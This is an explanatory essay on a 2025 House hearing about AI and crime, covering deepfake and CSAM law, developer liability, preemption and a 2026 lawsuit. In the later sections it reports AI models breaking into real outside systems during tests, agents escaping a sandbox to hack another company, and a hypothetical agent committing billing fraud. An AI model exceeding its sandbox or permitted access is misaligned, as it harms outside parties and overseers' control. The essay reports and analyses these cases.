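Bowne told McBath that one gap "may be closed soon" because H.R. 1283 would bring AI-generated CSAM within the definition in the criminal statute. That isn't quite what the bill does, since the definition has covered realistic computer-generated images since 2003. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025* (2025), mentions AI only in its titles and a heading, and it would make two changes.

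The first would remove the defense that no actual minor was used, so defendants could no longer escape conviction by proving that a realistic image came entirely from software. This would help prosecutors when nobody can tell how an image originated. But the ban would also cover realistic images that are neither obscene nor of any real child, and the Supreme Court protected such images in 2002. Congress had kept the defense partly to avoid conflicting with that ruling. Bowne acknowledged the problem when he told McBath that the amendment "still has to be constitutional."

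The second change would widen the definition of sexually explicit conduct for computer-generated images to include the "obscene exhibition" of the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female nipple, clothed or not. This change is probably easier to defend because the exhibition would have to be obscene. Section 1466A uses the same definition in its ban on obscene images, so the change would widen that ban too.

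Neither change would revive the possession charge against Anderegg, because Congress can't overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment with an ordinary statute.

Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill in February 2025. BillTrack50's *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it as in committee in July 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

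### The malicious deepfake

Biggs asked what protects a public figure if someone makes a convincing video of them saying something "totally outrageous." Redbord thought existing law would need additions. Venzke said commentary on politicians is at the core of the First Amendment, and gave the example of a Republican National Committee deepfake of President Biden announcing a draft for Ukraine. He seems to have combined two videos from 2023, since a conservative commentator made the one about the draft. When Biggs added malice to the hypothetical, Venzke agreed that defamation law still applies. Bowne said much the same, and added that malice could give the victim a civil claim.

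Biggs used "malice" to mean wanting to harm him. Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), it means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a public official who sues for defamation has to prove it. If the speaker hated the politician but honestly believed the statement, the politician loses. This test may be easier to meet with a deepfake than with an ordinary news story, because people who fabricate a speech know that the politician never gave it. Obvious parody remains protected, since no reasonable viewer would take it as fact.

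Biggs could sue for defamation and seek money, but he would have to identify whoever made the video, pay a lawyer and prove his case, and a judgment would be worth little against an anonymous account abroad. In a criminal case, the government investigates, can get search warrants, and can seek a prison sentence. But federal law has no general crime of defamation, so prosecutors would probably have nothing to charge unless the person used the video for something else, such as fraud or extortion.

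Congress could create a deepfake offense, but it would have to define the harm carefully. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A year later, Congress passed a narrower version covering only lies about certain medals told to get money or another tangible benefit. A deepfake offense written that way would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would mostly repeat the wire fraud law. An offense based on damage to reputation would add more to existing law but be harder to defend in court. In his oral testimony, Bowne proposed new offenses for "malicious use of AI" without specifying what harm a prosecutor would have to prove.

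### The law nobody mentioned

Biggs also asked what remedy victims of these fakes have. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 was much of the answer for sexual deepfakes, but no member or witness mentioned it aloud.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or realistic AI fakes. If the person is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three years for images of minors. For minors, the prosecutor must show an intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Because the act covers nudity as well as sexual conduct, it can apply to some "nudified" pictures of children that fall outside the child pornography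 definition.

It also covers sextortion. Someone who threatens to publish a fake image to coerce or extort the victim faces up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if the image shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The act doesn't punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it private, and it doesn't let victims sue whoever made the image. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 and sent to the House, would give victims a federal right to sue over sexual deepfakes, but it would not create a new crime.

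### Longer sentences and rules for altered evidence

Bowne suggested longer sentences when AI increases a crime's scale or harm, or makes it more expensive to investigate. He and Redbord also wanted changes to the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow. The guidelines already recommend longer sentences for frauds that use sophisticated means, cause larger losses or target vulnerable victims, so adding an increase for using AI could punish the same facts twice.

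A sentencing increase for using AI could also become nearly automatic. The guideline for child pornography adds time for using a computer, which may once have singled out unusual offenders. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that this increase applied to more than 95 percent of offenders sentenced for crimes other than producing the material. If most fraudsters come to use AI, an increase for using it would do as little to help a judge distinguish among them. Bowne's version is better because it depends on what AI changed about the crime. In November 2025, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which takes the simpler approach of raising the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI.

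Redbord's third legal proposal was to modernize the standards for AI-altered evidence, although he didn't say how. Under the current federal rule, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. That is a low standard if anyone can clone a voice. A higher standard would make it harder to use real recordings, including those that victims make of their abusers.

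The federal courts usually draft such rules themselves. In August 2025, their rules committee published a proposal to make some AI-generated evidence meet the reliability standards for expert witnesses. The proposal covers evidence that a party openly presents as machine-generated, such as a software analysis, but not fakes passed off as real. The committee had drafted a separate rule for deepfakes. A party challenging a recording would first have to produce evidence that it was fake, and the other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. The committee kept that draft in reserve because courts had seen few such disputes.

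## Should AI developers answer for crimes committed with their systems?

Members said little about developer liability during the hearing, and nobody asked whether the company behind a voice-cloning tool should pay when a scammer uses it. The clearest demand for liability came from the consumer group Public Citizen, in a letter that McBath put into the record. Public Citizen asked Congress to pass AI legislation with product liability, transparency and safety requirements, and to hold developers accountable "when their tools are used to commit or enable crimes." It wanted this "especially" for companies that had skipped reasonable precautions, such as independent audits, incident reports and safety standards. The word "especially" leaves open whether a developer who took every precaution should also be liable.

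The witnesses discussed the subject only briefly. Knott asked Redbord whether cartels could exploit legitimate software built in the United States. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Redbord replies that the government should go after the bad actors "as opposed to necessarily the lawful services that they're using." He was talking about blockchain services, but the same reasoning would protect most AI developers. Bowne suggested in one sentence that Congress look at AI safety and transparency requirements, without specifying what a developer would have to do.

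Venzke warned about the side effects of such duties. He argued that requiring a company to search users' messages, report what they do online or weaken encryption makes it part of government surveillance, and that this may sometimes violate the Fourth Amendment. He had the same worry about limits on publishing models and code.

McBath also submitted a statement from the Copyright Alliance about alleged wrongdoing by AI developers themselves rather than by their users. Kupferschmid (2025), in *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*, accused AI companies of training their models on pirated books and called the redistribution of such works "possibly criminal." He also cited "one of today's panelists, Professor Michael Smith," who did not testify at this hearing, so he may have adapted a text written for another one.

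### Why prosecutors can seldom charge a developer

Someone who helps another person commit a crime, which lawyers call aiding and abetting, can be guilty of it too. Prosecutors must prove that the helper took an active step to further the crime and intended it to succeed. A company isn't guilty just because it knows some of its customers are criminals.

Two cases in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, show when a company can be held criminally responsible for its customers' crimes. Backpage ran a website full of prostitution ads. Its staff edited the ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors said FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its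 other customers, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The department never explained why, so the case is a weak precedent.

A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx, and the maker of a "nudifying" app who advertises it for use on classmates more like Backpage.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case over terrorists' use of social media. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, which is more than providing a service that bad actors misuse.

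Prosecutors can also charge a company for its own recklessness. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, but the jury acquitted the company. According to Just Security, an AI developer could be at risk of such a charge if it received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and still refused to adopt feasible safeguards. But most of the crimes discussed at the hearing were frauds, which require intent, not just recklessness.

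The Justice Department showed little interest in prosecuting developers for crimes others commit with their tools. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of its Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." A speech doesn't bind later prosecutors, but the rule he described is sound, because prison is a harsh punishment for building a useful tool that a stranger misuses. The case for holding developers responsible is stronger in civil law, where courts decide who pays for the harm.

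### Three civil rules, applied to one scam

Suppose a company sells a service that can copy any voice from a ten-second clip. A scammer uploads a clip from a student's public video, calls her grandmother in the cloned voice, and gets $10,000. The grandmother can't find the scammer, so she sues the company.

Under **negligence**, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. One well-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that skipping a precaution is careless if

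B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Say the company makes a million clones a year. It could require the person being cloned to read out a random sentence, at 50 cents a clone, or $500,000 a year. Without the check, scammers use the service to take $10,000 each from 150 people. The check would stop 100 of those scams and save $1 million, so it would be careless to skip it. If it would stop only 20 scams and save $200,000, the company could reasonably do without it. (All these numbers are invented.)

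The best argument for a negligence standard is that it gives developers a reason to take precautions, because a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable. The audits and safety standards on Public Citizen's list would help a court decide what counts as reasonable. The best argument against the standard is that negligence is hard and expensive for victims to prove. The grandmother would have to find out what the company knew and pay experts to say what it should have done, which could easily cost more than she lost.

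She would face two other problems. First, courts in many states are reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss when the parties are strangers. Second, the company would blame the scammer. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the Senate from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Even if she won, a court might assign 90 percent of the fault to the scammer and leave the company owing her $1,000. Arnold recommended joint and several liability, which would let her collect the full $10,000 from the company.

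**Product liability** concerns the product rather than the company's behavior. The grandmother would argue that the service's design was defective because a safer version, with the consent check, was feasible. In many states, the court would compare costs and benefits much as it would for negligence. The rule has the advantage of focusing on safeguards that developers control, and it can apply to other companies that sell the product. But the service is meant to copy voices convincingly, so it's awkward to call that a defect. Arnold also noted that courts had not settled whether AI systems are products.

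An even bigger obstacle is that product liability generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss, so the grandmother would probably lose her case. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after sextortion would not face that obstacle. Public Citizen asked for product liability in a letter largely about scams, but product liability would do little for most scam victims unless Congress changed this rule.

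Under **strict liability**, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. In the example, it would still install the check, because $500,000 is less than the $1 million in losses the check prevents. But it would also owe $500,000 to the 50 victims the check didn't save. Under negligence, it would owe them nothing. The best argument for strict liability is that victims get paid and the company has a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of yet.

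The best argument against holding developers liable is that they would have to pay for crimes they couldn't reasonably prevent. A developer would pass the cost on to honest customers, including people who use a voice clone because illness has taken their voice, or it might stop offering the service. Someone who gives a model away has no customers to charge. Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not for ordinary scams.

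Models that anyone can download make all three rules harder to apply. The developer can't see who is using the model, and a user can remove the safeguards. Arnold suggested considering strict liability for harm from stolen or openly published models, but said that punishing only theft would backfire, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen." Liability for open publication would come close to the limits that Venzke feared.

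Negligence seems the best fit for scams, ideally with a statute that lets victims recover financial losses and sets out basic precautions. It need not require the surveillance Venzke described, because a company can check that a speaker has agreed to a voice clone without listening to what customers later do with it. State attorneys general could bring cases that are too small for individual victims to pursue. Strict liability makes more sense for rare catastrophes, where a company that misjudges reasonable care could cause enormous harm.

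### What if the AI commits the crime?

The example so far has involved a human criminal. Bowne told the subcommittee that liability is "unclear or altogether absent" for "autonomous criminal activity." Knott asked how far off such crime was, but nobody discussed who would be guilty of it. Three witnesses thought it had at least begun, though they meant different things by it. Venzke instead talked about AI scores that help decide who gets a loan or a home, and said people largely defer to them.

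An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' writing, gives the example of a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximize its receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts using false billing codes to get more money from the government. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully," and no person in the example did so. The hospital is also hard to convict, because a company's guilt usually depends on its employees' intent. The article suggests that prosecutors will turn to civil statutes, or that legislatures will lower the mental state required for some crimes.

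In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

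These incidents support the witnesses who said that AI could already carry out much of a crime by itself. They also show the gap in intent that Bowne had in mind. The federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and Anthropic says the testers thought the targets were simulated. But the witnesses were describing criminals who hand their work to AI, whereas in these cases the developer itself was running the system and no criminal was involved.

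That makes civil liability much easier to justify than in the voice-cloning example. There was no scammer to blame, and Anthropic controlled the test environment. A company could be negligent if it tells a model to attack something without first checking the internet connection. There is also a reasonable case for strict liability, which courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Arnold proposed it in 2023 for harm from "self-directed goal-seeking" by models, arguing that "the model did it" should not be a defense.

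In his last turn, Biggs said that people are still the "first mover" in decisions but that at some point the algorithm will be. In Anthropic's tests, a person still moved first by setting the task. An OpenAI incident that July may come closer to what Biggs described. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that ChatGPT had hacked into another AI company "on its own."

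Biggs also asked how soon an algorithm alone would decide whether there was probable cause, the reasonable basis police need for a search or arrest warrant. Bowne replied that it depends on how much authority people give AI agents. Perumal would match human oversight to the risk of each decision. Venzke said "the role of AI is a choice" and thought probable cause should probably remain "truly a human activity." Redbord, as an "old school prosecutor," was happy to leave it to judges.

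The Supreme Court requires a neutral magistrate to decide whether to issue a warrant, so software is unlikely to replace judges soon. More likely, a judge will sign a warrant because software produced a high score, without asking how often the software is wrong. Venzke described that kind of deference in lending and housing, but no one applied the point to warrants.

### The state AI moratorium

States were already writing AI laws while Congress debated whether to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. On July 1, two weeks before the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

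Public Citizen called it hypocritical to warn about AI crime while supporting "blanket immunity for AI companies," which overstated the moratorium's effect. As Venzke told Knott, the House version exempted criminal laws, so a state could still have prosecuted a scammer. It also exempted some laws that apply to everyone. The laws at risk were those written specifically for AI. Venzke mentioned Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices against simulation, and dozens of state laws on sexual deepfakes. He said it wasn't clear whether these would count as generally applicable, and that civil penalties are often needed alongside criminal ones.

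Darrell Issa, a California Republican, argued for a single national rule two months later at another Judiciary subcommittee's hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He counted about a thousand pieces of state legislation and said that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China catch up. His argument has some merit, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can end up governing users in Texas, who had no vote on it. The argument is weaker when Congress has no rule of its own to offer, because stopping the states would then leave no AI-specific rule at all.

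Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, told the hearing that if Congress preempts state AI law, it also preempts negligence and product liability claims unless the statute explicitly preserves them. He cited the Supreme Court's decision in Riegel v. Medtronic. These claims come mainly from state common law, which judges develop case by case. Under a bill that fails to preserve them, the grandmother could lose her right to sue even if her state had never passed an AI law. For this reason, Arnold had asked Congress in 2023 to include a savings clause, which expressly preserves state remedies.

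Venzke told McBath that preemption "doesn't need to be all or nothing." Congress could set one national rule for testing the most powerful models and leave fraud, deepfakes and lawsuits to the states. Public Citizen opposed a moratorium of any length, but it objected to preemption only where it would override stronger state laws. That position would leave room for a national minimum.

### Preemption and liability since the hearing

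Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An attempt to include preemption in the 2025 defense bill had failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

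In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a nonbinding framework for legislation. It favored targeted preemption and cautioned against open-ended liability, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) noted in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft bill that differed from the framework on developer liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Her draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. It is unsettled whether that protection covers AI-generated text or audio.

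Federal pressure may have had some effect even without a statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law.

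Congress's proposals became narrower. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A state could still have punished someone for using a cloned voice in a scam. But it's unclear whether the state could have required developers to build in a consent check, since that could count as regulating development.

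The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These overlap heavily with the precautions on Public Citizen's list. The bill leaves generally applicable law in place, which should help preserve ordinary negligence claims. But it would give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page. That would weaken their incentive to be thorough.

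On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Her proposal is close to what Public Citizen asked for in 2025, and it may do better in the House once Democrats take control in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill itself beyond its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23.

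### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, a much more drastic remedy than anything in the 2025 letter. They aren't seeking compensation for scam victims.

The nonprofits' lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. No statute bans that outright, so they will have to persuade the court that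 existing law makes it unlawful.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly." Such remarks show that the companies know about the general risk, but that knowledge alone doesn't make their work unlawful. The specific incidents in the complaint are probably more useful. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

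The complaint also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This is the plaintiffs' best argument for an injunction, because liability for damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and after a large enough disaster nobody could compensate the victims. But it offers little reason to freeze new models because of voice-clone scams, since a company could pay for those losses. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.
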